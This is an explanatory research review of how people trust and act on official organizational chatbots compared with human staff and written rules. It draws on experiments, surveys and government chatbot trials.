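# How Much People Rely on Official Chatbots Compared with Human Staff and Written Rules

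## What is an official chatbot, and what does it mean to rely on one?

An official chatbot is one that an organization offers through its own channel, such as a website or an app, or one that users reasonably take to speak for the organization. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, June 2026), a review of the research, uses nearly the same definition and includes customer-service chatbots, medical assistants and tools that answer employees' questions. Whether a chatbot is official depends on who appears to be answering. The same model can power both an airline's official chatbot and ChatGPT, which is a general-purpose chatbot even when someone asks it about the airline's refunds.

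Governments have adopted such chatbots quickly. The United States launched America.gov on September 29, 2026. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits and eligibility, but at launch it could not file an application (The News International, *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services*, 2026). Singapore was testing a government chatbot in August 2026, and its makers said it was not a replacement for helplines or officers (CNA, *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible*, 2026). Researchers who interviewed officials at 22 US state agencies found that the agencies mostly used their chatbots for routine questions about programs and services (summarized in Parker, *Researchers Examine How AI Chatbots Are Shaping Government Operations*, 2026).

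People who want to know an organization's rules have long been able to ask a member of staff or read the rules themselves. An official chatbot is a third way to find out. It is slightly odd because it carries the organization's name, but usually nobody at the organization has read its answer before the customer does.

### How the answer comes about, and where it goes wrong

In a typical design, the organization splits its web pages into short passages, and a program converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, the program converts it in the same way and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, then writes an answer, with instructions to use only those passages. Filters check the question and the draft answer, and block anything the organization does not want its chatbot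 to discuss. Engineers call this combination of search and writing retrieval-augmented generation. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, the October 2025 public record of the British government's chatbot, describes this design, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writing the answers.

Errors can enter at several points. A passenger might cancel a flight and ask the airline's chatbot how much the refund will be. The search may retrieve the wrong passage, such as the one about flights the airline cancelled, and the model may then summarize the wrong rule accurately. Or the search may find the right passage, but the answer gives the amount and leaves out the deadline for claiming it. The model may also produce a hallucination, a plausible answer that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on, such as an amount that appears on none of the airline's pages.

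Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. A passenger who opens the linked page will probably notice that an invented figure is missing from it. The wrong passage is harder to catch, because it does appear on the linked page, and only someone who knows which rule applies will see the problem. The passenger will notice an omission only by reading beyond the part that the chatbot summarized.

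Limits on what a chatbot may discuss can also change quickly. The America.gov chatbot at first contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, but within about a day it had stopped addressing certain political questions, according to *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) found that some users got answers and others got refusals. So two people who ask the same official source the same question can get different impressions of the official position.

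### Believing, doubting, checking and acting

People use "trust" to mean several things that researchers need to distinguish. In the strict sense, trust is an attitude in which someone expects a source to give correct and well-meant answers. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Perceived authority is the belief that a source is entitled to state the organization's rules, whether or not it is. For example, a passenger may think ChatGPT is accurate but know it has no authority to set an airline's refunds, yet assume that an answer from the airline's own mediocre chatbot is the airline's answer. Both branding and style can strengthen this belief. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that citations, structured answers and assertive phrasing reinforce perceived authority by imitating how experts communicate.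 Trust transfer occurs when trust in an organization extends to a tool that carries its name.

Blanchard and colleagues add a sequence of three steps that a user may or may not go through. Skepticism is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or needs checking. A user can become skeptical because the answer looks implausible or contradicts something they know, or because they know that chatbots tend to get that kind of content wrong, such as figures or policy provisions. A disclaimer, which is a notice that the chatbot can be wrong or that its answers are not binding advice, is mainly meant to prompt skepticism. Verification is checking the answer against another source. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish attempting verification from succeeding at it, since a user can check and still miss the error. Reliance is behavior in which the answer shapes what the person decides or does. Courts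 use the word differently, for an element of a legal claim.

No step guarantees the next. A passenger may doubt the chatbot's figure and use it anyway because the telephone queue is forty minutes long. Another may reject a correct figure on a hunch. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly argue that trust guides the intention to rely, but that the wish to save time or effort also affects what people do.

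*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much attitudes and behavior can differ. Participants made a real donation decision after discussing it with an AI chatbot, another person, or nobody. The chatbot was an advisor on a research platform, not an official one. Participants rated the AI advisors as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but donations did not differ across the three groups. A survey alone would have suggested that the AI had more influence.

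### What researchers have and have not measured

This matters because Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all studies measure reliance, the end of the sequence, while few measure skepticism or verification directly. Of the 18 studies in their table, all examine reliance, 6 examine verification, 2 examine skepticism, and none examines all three. When a warning or a citation changes what people do in such a study, the researchers usually infer, without observing it, that people became more doubtful or checked more.

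The second gap is larger for this report. Blanchard and colleagues judge direct field studies of official chatbots to be rare, and most of their evidence comes from related situations: car shopping with an AI search tool, trivia quizzes, maze puzzles with simulated advice, and medical students using ChatGPT for diagnosis. They think the field does not yet have the evidence to determine whether official chatbots make people less careful than ordinary search or other sources do. They also note that a branded interface may make it harder for users to judge accuracy, and that hardly anyone has studied this.

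Records from real deployments do not yet show how much the public relies on official chatbots. In the state-agency interviews, officials reported what their chatbots had changed, but the interviews did not measure what members of the public did with the answers. *GovChat*, the first empirical study to use logs of generative chatbots in government, covers 3,216 conversations from 15 state and local jurisdictions, but the users were officials.

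The wider literature on AI advice has related weaknesses. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance against the correctness of the advice. Twenty of them used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks unrelated to their own lives, and 7 used simulated AI. Someone classifying birds for a small payment has less reason to check the advice than someone whose refund depends on it, and perhaps less reason to defer to it. Such experiments are decent evidence of how people treat advice in general. They are little evidence of how an official name affects reliance, and no evidence of how accurate chatbots are now, because researchers often plant the errors themselves.

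### Weight of advice

Where the answer is a number, the usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice. A person makes a first estimate, sees the advice, and gives a final estimate. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, a 2021 comparison of AI and human advice, gives the standard formula:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a passenger expects a refund of $200, the chatbot gives a figure of $400, and the passenger settles on $350. The passenger has moved $150 out of a possible $200, so the weight is 150 ÷ 200, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and a weight of 1 means the passenger adopted the chatbot's figure.

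The formula is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the chatbot's figure had been $205 and the passenger had moved from $200 to $215, the weight would be 15 ÷ 5, or 3, which suggests an enormous influence even though the advice differed from the first estimate by only $5. If the two are equal, the weight is undefined. Researchers therefore drop cases where the two are close and cut extreme values back to the range from 0 to 1, and these choices can affect the result.

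In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), the ranking of sources depends on how the results are averaged. Sixty-nine people played the manager of a city and forecast figures such as the number of applications to a grant program. They then saw a recommendation labeled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant, or a human expert. The sources were simulated, with all recommendations fixed in advance. Averaged person by person, the weight of advice was 0.38 for the city's AI, 0.41 for the personal assistant and 0.44 for the expert. Fitting a single weight to all the rounds for each source, which gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast, put the city's AI highest at 0.65, against 0.55 for each of the others. Neither ranking settles which source people rely on most, because the margins of error overlap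 widely and everyone saw the sources in the same order and on different tasks.

Weight of advice also doesn't measure whether the advice was correct. If the airline owes $400, the passenger who settled on $350 should have moved further, but if it owes $200, the same weight of 0.75 means a $150 mistake.

### Why agreement is not enough

Many questions to an official chatbot have yes-or-no answers. For these, the simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of the chatbot's answers that a user follows. It is also the easiest measure to misread. If a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a user follows 85 of the right answers and 8 of the 10 wrong ones, agreement is 93%, even though the user followed most of the wrong answers.

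| | User follows | User does not follow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot is right | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Chatbot is wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

Overreliance is following an answer that is wrong, and its rate is the share of wrong answers that the user follows. This user follows 8 of 10, or 80%. Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring an answer that is right, and its rate here is 5 of 90, or about 6%. The user's overall agreement with the chatbot is 93%, which looks sensible because the chatbot is right 90% of the time, but it doesn't show how many of the wrong answers the user follows. A second user who followed all 90 right answers and only 3 of the wrong ones would also agree 93% of the time, with an overreliance rate of 30%.

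How often users agree with a chatbot doesn't show whether they can tell right answers from wrong ones, because right answers are far more common. A user who followed nine answers in ten at random would agree with the chatbot exactly as often as it was right, without being able to tell which answers were good.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how accurate the source is, so that users follow right answers and not wrong ones. Avoiding the wrong ones is harder, because a user may know that a chatbot is right nine times in ten without knowing which answers are wrong. To identify those, the user needs some sign that a particular answer is doubtful, or a check that finds the error.

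People sometimes agree with a chatbot because they already thought the same. For this reason, *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) counted only cases where the user's first answer differed from the system's. It used the switch fraction, which is the share of those cases in which the user changed to the system's answer. Suppose the first user in the example had written down an answer to each yes-or-no question beforehand, and had differed from the chatbot on 20 of its right answers and 5 of its wrong ones. To match the totals in the table, the user must have switched in 15 of the 20 cases and 3 of the 5, so the switch fraction is 18 of 25, or 72%. Of the 8 cases of overreliance, the user gave up a correct answer in 3 and had been wrong from the start in the other 5.

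Some researchers therefore define overreliance more narrowly. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review counts the cases in which a person dropped a correct first answer for wrong advice, then divides by all cases in which the person and the advice initially disagreed. In this example that gives 3 of 25, or 12%, whereas the broader definition gives 80% for the same behavior. Published rates can be compared only if their denominators are defined the same way. The broader rate often suits official chatbots better, since many people who ask about a rule have no first answer of their own.

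All of these measures assume one question, one answer and one decision. Ibrahim and colleagues object that chatbot conversations rarely follow this pattern. A passenger may accept the sum, doubt the deadline, ask two more questions and leave with the general impression that refunds are generous. They propose also recording other behavior, such as whether people click on the sources and what they ask next. These records would also help fill the gap in data on verification.

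Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, kept the open conversation but used questions with two possible answers, so they could count who was persuaded. Participants discussed science, logic and probability puzzles with language models instructed to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. These were general-purpose assistants with no organization's name attached. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded participants 48% of the time, against 38% for the helpful one, and the researchers found no advantage for a helpful record. The passenger with the refund question is closer to the second situation, because they learn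 the correct answer only when the payment arrives weeks later, if they learn it at all.

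## Do people take a chatbot's word as readily as a staff member's?

An airline passenger asking about a refund deadline might prefer to ask an agent rather than a chatbot, and might find the same sentence more believable when an agent has signed it, but still act on the chatbot's answer. Most studies measure only one of these (preference, credibility or action), and their results look contradictory if read as answers to the same question.

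Most people say they trust human experts more than chatbots, and they rate identical text somewhat lower when they think an AI wrote it. There is less evidence about what they do. People clearly act on advice from chatbots, but researchers have rarely offered the same advice from a human for comparison. None of the studies in this section observed members of the public acting on answers from both a working government or hospital chatbot and that organization's staff.

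### Whom people say they trust

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 UK adults. The survey covered AI chatbots in general, not official ones, and each participant rated their trust in six kinds of source on two topics. Of those asked about public services, 71% trusted chatbots at least somewhat, compared with 69% for legal matters, 67% for health, 63% for elections and 38% for personal relationships. Chatbots ranked above newspapers, television and social media, but below experts, online search, and friends and family. The one exception was climate change, where people trusted chatbots more than they trusted friends and family.

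Much of this trust is weak. On public services, 24% trusted chatbots "very much". The sample came from an online research platform, and 93% had used a language model, compared with 58% of the public in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. People who used chatbots at least weekly had 3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting them, so trust across the whole country is probably lower.

Experts are also a demanding comparison for chatbots. Enock and Margetts asked about a specialist in each topic, whereas someone who rings a helpline gets whoever answers. We don't know where the public would rank a helpline agent.

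*Trusting Humans or Bots?*, a 2025 experiment, comes closer to the case of official chatbots. In it, 318 Chinese citizens imagined using an official platform to ask about a government agency's office hours. Some read that a human would handle the question, and others that a government chatbot would. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the service, but the chatbot group saw more risk in it and were less willing to use it. This is a little surprising, since a wrong answer about office hours would at worst lead to a wasted trip.

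No chatbot answered anything in that experiment, so the results describe attitudes toward the idea of a chatbot. About 90% of the participants had a university degree. The paper cites earlier research in which chatbots reduced people's willingness to contact the government by up to 18.1%, compared with human representatives.

### The same answer under different names

To isolate the effect of a label, researchers can show everyone the same text and change only who supposedly wrote it.

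In a February 2024 experiment, 1,059 German adults imagined a friend who wanted advice on sunscreen containing nanoparticles. They then read information from either a fictional chatbot called ChatAI or a human scientist. On seven-point scales, participants rated the scientist as more trustworthy (5.64 against 5.11) and the scientist's information as more credible (5.38 against 4.96). They also thought the scientist was more objective. The researchers had predicted that the chatbot would get higher trust and credibility ratings because people would see a machine as more objective.

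Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding trust toward human versus AI-generated health information*, varied both the real author of health answers and the author named on the label. They took health questions that medical professionals had answered, had GPT-4 answer them at similar length, and showed the answers to 142 people. Participants did not know that some of the labels were false. Answers labelled as human scored 4.04 out of 5 for trust, and those labelled as AI scored 3.82, regardless of who had written them.

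A second study by Sun and colleagues used eye-tracking and body sensors on 40 people in a laboratory. It supported the survey's findings, and people's eye movements also differed with the label. A statistical model using the gaze and body data could distinguish high from low trust, as participants reported it on a questionnaire, 73% of the time. Neither study required participants to make a health decision.

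The largest of these experiments is Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg's *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026). In July 2025 they showed 1,502 US adults fictional conversations in which someone asked for health advice. They attributed the advice to a licensed nurse replying through an online patient portal, an "AI nurse" described as trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. The text was the same whichever source was named, and no participant talked to a real chatbot.

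These experiments used different scales, so the last column of the table below divides each gap by the length of its scale to allow a crude comparison.

| Study | What people rated | Human label | AI label | Gap as share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Trust in the information (1–5) | 4.04 | 3.82 | 5.5% |
| German sunscreen experiment | Credibility of the information (1–7) | 5.38 | 4.96 | 7.0% |
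| Landrum and colleagues, ChatGPT | Credibility of the advice (1–5) | 3.53 | 3.21 | 8.0% |
| Landrum and colleagues, AI nurse | Credibility of the advice (1–5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 10.0% |
| Landrum and colleagues, ChatGPT | Whether the patient should follow it (1–4) | 3.36 | 3.22 | 4.7% |
| Landrum and colleagues, AI nurse | Whether the patient should follow it (1–4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 5.3% |

People favoured the source labelled human every time, but only modestly. In the nurse study, the gap was smaller, relative to the scale, for willingness to follow the advice than for the advice's credibility. Participants rated the human nurse as more competent than either AI, but rated all three above the midpoint for competence.

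Advice labeled as coming from an "AI nurse" scored no better than ChatGPT's, and the small difference between them was not significant. Landrum and colleagues suggest that people may already think ChatGPT is good at most subjects, or may simply be used to it, whereas the AI nurse was new to them. The result has limited relevance to official chatbots because a label like "AI nurse" describes a specialty without showing patients that their own hospital vouches for the answer.

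The content of the advice also affected how credible participants found it. In two of the scenarios, some participants read advice that matched common expectations, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Others read accurate but surprising advice, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because the details made a heart attack unlikely. The expected advice scored 3.46 for credibility and the surprising advice 3.12, a gap similar to the one between the nurse and the AI sources. The gap between expected and surprising advice was more than twice as large for chest discomfort as for a question about diet.

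This matters for official answers because rules are often surprising. A passenger who is sure that airlines always refund cancelled trips may disbelieve a correct answer from anyone. Landrum warned in an interview that the study examined how people evaluate advice, not whether they can tell when it is wrong (Dolan 2026, *People trust human nurses more than AI*).

### When readers judge only the text

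Without a label, people often rate the machine's writing higher. In the survey by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4's answers scored 3.97 for trust and the professionals' answers 3.89, averaged over true and false labels. That difference is statistically significant but small, about a third as large as the label's effect. The gap was much wider in a 2026 survey, where 62 adults rated unlabeled answers to questions about prostate cancer. Answers from ChatGPT and Claude scored 4.16 out of 5, and physicians' answers scored 3.62.

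*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with legal questions, which are closer to those people ask an official chatbot. The researchers wrote 18 short cases about UK traffic, planning and property law, and lawyers and GPT-4o each answered all of them. Participants then rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

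In the first experiment, 50 people who did not know who had written each answer gave the model's advice 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. Another 50 people saw every answer correctly labeled, and the difference disappeared, with 7.42 for the model and 7.30 for the lawyers. The second experiment repeated the unlabeled version with 78 new people, and the model's advice again scored higher, 7.08 to 6.82.

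Readers as a group felt more confident acting on the model's advice, and the third experiment makes it less likely that this was because they took it for a lawyer's. When 110 other people guessed who had written each answer, they did better than chance, so at least some readers can probably recognize a model's style.

The model's advice was not necessarily better. In one case, a council had rejected a homeowner's metal fence and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o's advice was to comply with the council and seek professional help. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, and that the rules restrict its material or color only in special cases, such as conservation areas and listed buildings. A homeowner who followed the model's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build.

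The equal ratings for labeled advice may not carry over to other fields. Schneiders and colleagues cite a study of 1,183 people who preferred a human doctor to a doctor assisted by AI, and preferred either to an AI alone. They also cite research in which people rated medical advice as less reliable and less empathetic when AI had been involved, even under a physician's supervision. Also, participants rated how confident they would feel acting on advice in an imaginary case. None of them actually had a fence to build, so the ratings show their attitudes rather than their behavior.

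### What people do with the advice

The debate about whether people follow machines or humans predates ChatGPT. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion, in which people discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms humans. *Human aversion?* (2025) summarizes this as a double standard in which people penalize algorithms for errors they forgive in humans. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported algorithm appreciation, which *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) defines as following identical advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. Logg and colleagues found it in numerical estimates, forecasts and judgments of romantic attraction.

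Both findings can be true. The aversion Dietvorst describes arises after people see a machine make a mistake, so people who haven't seen it make a mistake may still trust it.

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to reconcile the two with a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. It covered 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. The researchers concluded that people favor AI when they both think it is more capable than a human at the task and see no need for the response to be tailored to the individual. Otherwise, people favor humans by about half a standard deviation, conventionally considered a medium-sized effect.

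In the meta-analysis, appreciation of AI was stronger in studies that measured attitudes than in studies that measured behavior. If people generally relied on AI while saying they preferred humans, we would expect the opposite pattern.

Another meta-analysis separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from people who must decide whether to follow it. It found a strong "human superiority effect" among those making the decision, according to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*. The participants in the sunscreen and nurse experiments were bystanders, since they judged advice meant for a friend or a fictional patient. Their modest preference for humans may therefore understate how much people prefer human advice for themselves.

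Individual experiments with language models show that people act on AI advice, but only partly. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in South Korea in spring 2024 with 400 employees who had workplace pensions. Each person divided a hypothetical pension balance among 11 investment products, saw a recommended division, and could then revise their own. Their bonus depended on how the investments performed. Half the participants saw an aggressive recommendation from GPT-4 Turbo, and half saw a cautious one from GPT-4o. Participants knew only that the recommendation came from an AI.

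After seeing the recommendation, 81% changed their portfolio. Of these, 95% moved toward the advice, and on average they made about half of the change it suggested. To measure the effect on the whole group, Choi and colleagues compared the final portfolios of people who had seen the aggressive advice with those of people who had seen the cautious advice. The gap between them was about 37% of the gap between the two recommendations. Whether people got aggressive or cautious advice affected how much risk they took, but had no detectable effect on their expected return for a given amount of risk.

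This experiment had no human adviser, so it cannot show whether people would have moved further toward a person's advice. Choi and colleagues note, however, that people also tend to move toward advice from another person while giving too much weight to their own first judgment.

Two experiments from the previous section did include a human. Neither the forecasts in Liu and Sinchaisri's study nor the donations in the study by Maier and colleagues showed a clear difference in behavior. The donors' attitudes favored the AI, the opposite of what we would expect if people claimed to distrust machines but secretly relied on them.

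Customer service provides some evidence from real transactions. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) summarizes a 2019 field study in which Luo and colleagues found that a chatbot sold as much as professional human agents, but that purchases fell when it disclosed that it was a machine. Official chatbots normally identify themselves as chatbots, so the result with disclosure is the relevant one for them.

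Still, whether people buy from a chatbot is an imperfect measure of whether they would believe its answer about the rules. Customers can walk away from a sales bot that puts them off, but a passenger asking about a refund still needs to know the deadline. The study also predates modern language models, and customers may have since become used to talking to machines.

### What food-benefit applicants said

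For people who apply for public benefits, the alternative to a chatbot is a caseworker who may be helpful, hostile or impossible to reach. Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, interviewed ten people who had dealt with the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the main US food-benefit program, all of whom had been rejected at least once. During the interviews, the participants tried a chatbot the researchers had built from GPT-4o and the program's policy manual. It resembled an official chatbot, but no agency offered it.

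Some applicants had mixed views of caseworkers and AI. One preferred to get information from caseworkers for their "experience and foresight", and thought that an AI would handle the same information "in a more stupid way". But the same applicant accused a caseworker of lying in their file about their income, and expected an AI to be neutral. Another saw no advantage in talking to a human about plain facts such as income, address and age, but wanted a person for the eligibility interview, where individual circumstances come up.

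Several applicants valued things that have little to do with accuracy. One felt that an application meant more when somebody listened in person. Another liked being able to ask a chatbot questions all day without bothering anyone. Some worried that an AI would apply the rules more harshly than a caseworker, although the chatbot they tried only gave information.

They also differed on whether to check the chatbot's answers. One applicant said they would definitely use it to avoid an hour on hold, but would then check its answer by looking for the website and calling the office, which could mean waiting on hold anyway. Five of the ten accepted its answers without checking them, even though the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong.

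Jo and colleagues observe that these preferences rested more on belief than on evidence. The applicants had no figures on how often caseworkers or chatbots got the rules right. Ten people recruited from an online forum cannot show how common any of these views is, and the session was a trial rather than a real application. But the interviews show that one person can want a caseworker, distrust caseworkers and use a chatbot.

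### Why people might prefer staff but follow the chatbot

The simplest explanation is convenience. People can prefer staff and still trust a chatbot enough to act on its answer, and they may not need to trust it much when the alternative is an hour on hold. Enock and Margetts suggest that people may choose a source they trust enough over a more trusted one that is harder to reach. Their figures are compatible with this, since most people put experts first and still trusted chatbots at least somewhat on public services.

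The food-benefit interviews also support the convenience explanation, but *Trusting Humans or Bots?* cites research suggesting that many people would rather queue than deal with a government chatbot. None of the experiments here varied how long people had to wait for a human, so convenience is a plausible explanation that nobody has properly tested.

Good writing may also make up for an unpopular label. In everyday use, people compare answers they know come from a human with answers they know come from a chatbot. In the survey by Sun and colleagues, correctly labelled human answers scored 4.01 and correctly labelled chatbot answers scored 3.87. That gap is 0.14, compared with 0.22 for the label alone, so GPT-4's writing offset roughly a third of the label's effect. In the legal experiment, the chatbot's writing offset all of it. This explanation is reasonably well supported for written advice,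 but it is less clear that it applies to staff at a counter or on the telephone, who can ask questions before they answer.

The kind of question could matter too, as Qin and colleagues argue. The food-benefit applicant who wanted AI for plain facts and a human for the interview fits their theory closely. The legal experiment fits less well, because its cases depended on individual circumstances. People should therefore have favored the lawyers once they knew who had written what, but they did not. The Chinese experiment is harder to interpret, because a question about office hours needs no tailoring, yet people were still less willing to use the chatbot. Perhaps they doubted that it was more capable than an official, but the experiment did not measure that.

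Two studies count against the idea that people generally follow chatbots because they think them more neutral than staff. The Germans in the sunscreen experiment thought the scientist was more objective, and the Americans in the nurse study did not think AI advice was any less politically biased than the nurse's. The idea may better explain the behavior of people who already distrust the humans involved. In the nurse study, those who were more skeptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18), and Landrum and colleagues treat it as exploratory. The applicant who accused a caseworker of lying would also fit this explanation.

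Finally, people may follow official chatbots because they rarely see them fail. As Dietvorst and colleagues described it, algorithm aversion starts when people see an algorithm make a mistake. People who ask about a rule may never see one, and in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, a wrong model misled people more often when they got no feedback. If this explanation is right, people could quickly become less willing to follow an official chatbot after a well-publicized mistake. They might also become less willing to follow other agencies' chatbots because, according to research cited in *Trusting Humans or Bots?*, people are more likely to generalize from one AI's failure to AI as a whole than from one employee's failure to all employees.

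## Do people rely on the chatbot instead of the written rules?

An official chatbot usually draws its answers from the organization's written rules and links to them, so people can use both. A passenger who asks about refunds, for example, can compare the chatbot's answer with the linked page. The available evidence suggests that few people make this comparison. Whether this leaves them worse informed depends on how often the chatbot is right and how well they would have understood the page on their own.

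### A chatbot on a government page

The closest test is an online experiment run by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organization that applies behavioral science to public policy, with the charity Nesta. BIT's *AI chatbots in public services* (2023) describes the design and results, and a public write-up followed in January 2024.

In November 2023, just over 5,000 UK adults used government web pages to answer questions about two imaginary situations. In one, a landlord had raised the rent by 35% three months into a one-year fixed term. Participants had to say whether the landlord needed their agreement, when the rent could legally go up, and what they should do next. The other was about a child with constipation. Each situation had three multiple-choice questions, so scores ran from 0 to 6.

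One group saw only the standard page from GOV.UK or the NHS website. The other four groups saw the same page with a chatbot on it:

- a basic bot in the bottom corner of the page
- a similar corner bot with a cartoon character and the prompt "Ask Arthur"
- a full-page bot, which people had to scroll past to reach the official text
- a "transparent" full-page bot, which began by explaining how it was programmed and what the limits of AI advice were

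All four chatbots ran on an OpenAI model with instructions to answer from the relevant page. They looked official because they appeared on government pages, but they were prototypes for the experiment.

| | Participants | Messaged the bot | Agreed that AI is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page only | 1,090 | n/a | 46% |
| Corner bots | 2,040 | 26–31% | 53–56% |
| Full-page bots | 1,889 | 48–53% | 59% |

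Most people who had a bot just read the page. Only about 40% sent it a message, even though the bots in the corner of the page opened by themselves after 15 seconds.

The groups with a bot scored slightly lower than the group without one. BIT reviewed the conversations and found that the bots had not given wrong information. It attributes the lower scores to the bot being a distraction, because participants only had to pick a few facts out of a short text. According to the write-up, the groups with a bot also took longer, but the earlier slides report no overall difference in time, only that people who used the bot were slower than people who ignored it.

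People who messaged the bot scored higher than those who didn't, even though the groups given a bot scored lower overall. This can happen because BIT assigned the bots at random, but participants chose whether to use them. Suppose 40 people in 100 are careful and would score 5 from the page alone, while the other 60 would score 4. If only the careful people use the bot, and its presence lowers everyone's score by 0.1 points, the group's average will fall from 4.4 to 4.3, but users will average 4.9 and non-users 3.9.

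Seeing a bot raised trust in AI in general, whether or not people used it. The write-up gives an increase from 56% to 63%, which doesn't match the slides, but the direction is the same. Trust in AI was 59% with either full-page bot, so the transparent bot's warning made no difference. Trust in the information itself was slightly lower in the groups with full-page bots, where 90% and 89% found it trustworthy, compared with 92% of the page-only group.

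The main limitation is that the tasks were simple. Participants started on the right page, which was short and contained every answer. Someone with a real rent dispute has to find that page first, on a site with more than 700,000 pages, according to Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK. They may also need to combine several pages and work out which parts apply to them. BIT expects chatbots to help more with questions like these, such as eligibility for childcare. The experiment is decent evidence that people will read a short official page when they are given it, but little evidence of what they do when they have to find it themselves. Habits may also have changed since 2023.

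### When a chat answer replaces a search

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), participants had to find the information themselves. In spring 2023, 90 US crowd workers chose vehicles for an imaginary delivery business. Each of five tasks offered two SUVs, and the better one had more cargo space relative to its length. Some participants used a conventional search engine, and the other 51 used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences and gave no links. The study tested a general-purpose tool with no organization's name attached, but it did measure what people chose.

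The people with the AI tool took 1.6 minutes per task, about half the 3.4 minutes taken by those who searched. On the first four tasks, where the tool was mostly reliable, people with the tool were right 95% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 92% for those who searched.

For the last task, the researchers picked a vehicle that the model tended to get wrong, the Toyota 4Runner. The model would give its cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task specified seats down. Of the people with the AI tool, 47% chose correctly, compared with 93% of the searchers. An official chatbot makes the same kind of mistake when it quotes a real refund rule that applies to a different case.

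On the last task, all 27 people who got a wrong answer from the AI tool chose the wrong vehicle, and all 24 who got a right answer chose the right one. Some people avoided the error by asking for the measurements in several smaller questions, but nobody who received a wrong answer went back to check it. Participants still rated the AI tool as no less reliable than the search engine, and they enjoyed using it much more (4.41 out of 5, against 3.10).

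A second experiment suggests that people will check a chatbot's answer if they know which part to check. All 120 participants used a similar tool based on GPT-3, which for some of them highlighted in red any measurement the model had given a probability of 50% or less. On the difficult task, accuracy was 26% without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% when the tool also marked the more certain measurements in green. Most of the improvement came from people who saw the red measurement and asked again. Spatharioti and colleagues had made sure the tool had the correct measurements by then, so the result doesn't show that asking the same chatbot twice is a good check.

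### Where the help gets lost

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison with a different result. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults read descriptions of medical problems. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three groups consulted a general-purpose model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A fourth used whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or a trusted website, most often the NHS site, so many of them were reading official guidance.

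Using a model did not help participants choose the right course of action, which all four groups did about equally often, around 43% of the time overall. Participants who used a model were worse at naming a relevant condition, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the group without a model. Yet when Bean and colleagues gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%.

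The transcripts show where the help was lost.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's side of the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Some of the loss occurred because participants left out information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that gave only some of what was needed, and in 9 of those the participant never mentioned further symptoms. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

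The larger loss came afterwards, when participants didn't adopt relevant conditions that a model had mentioned. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct. They were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

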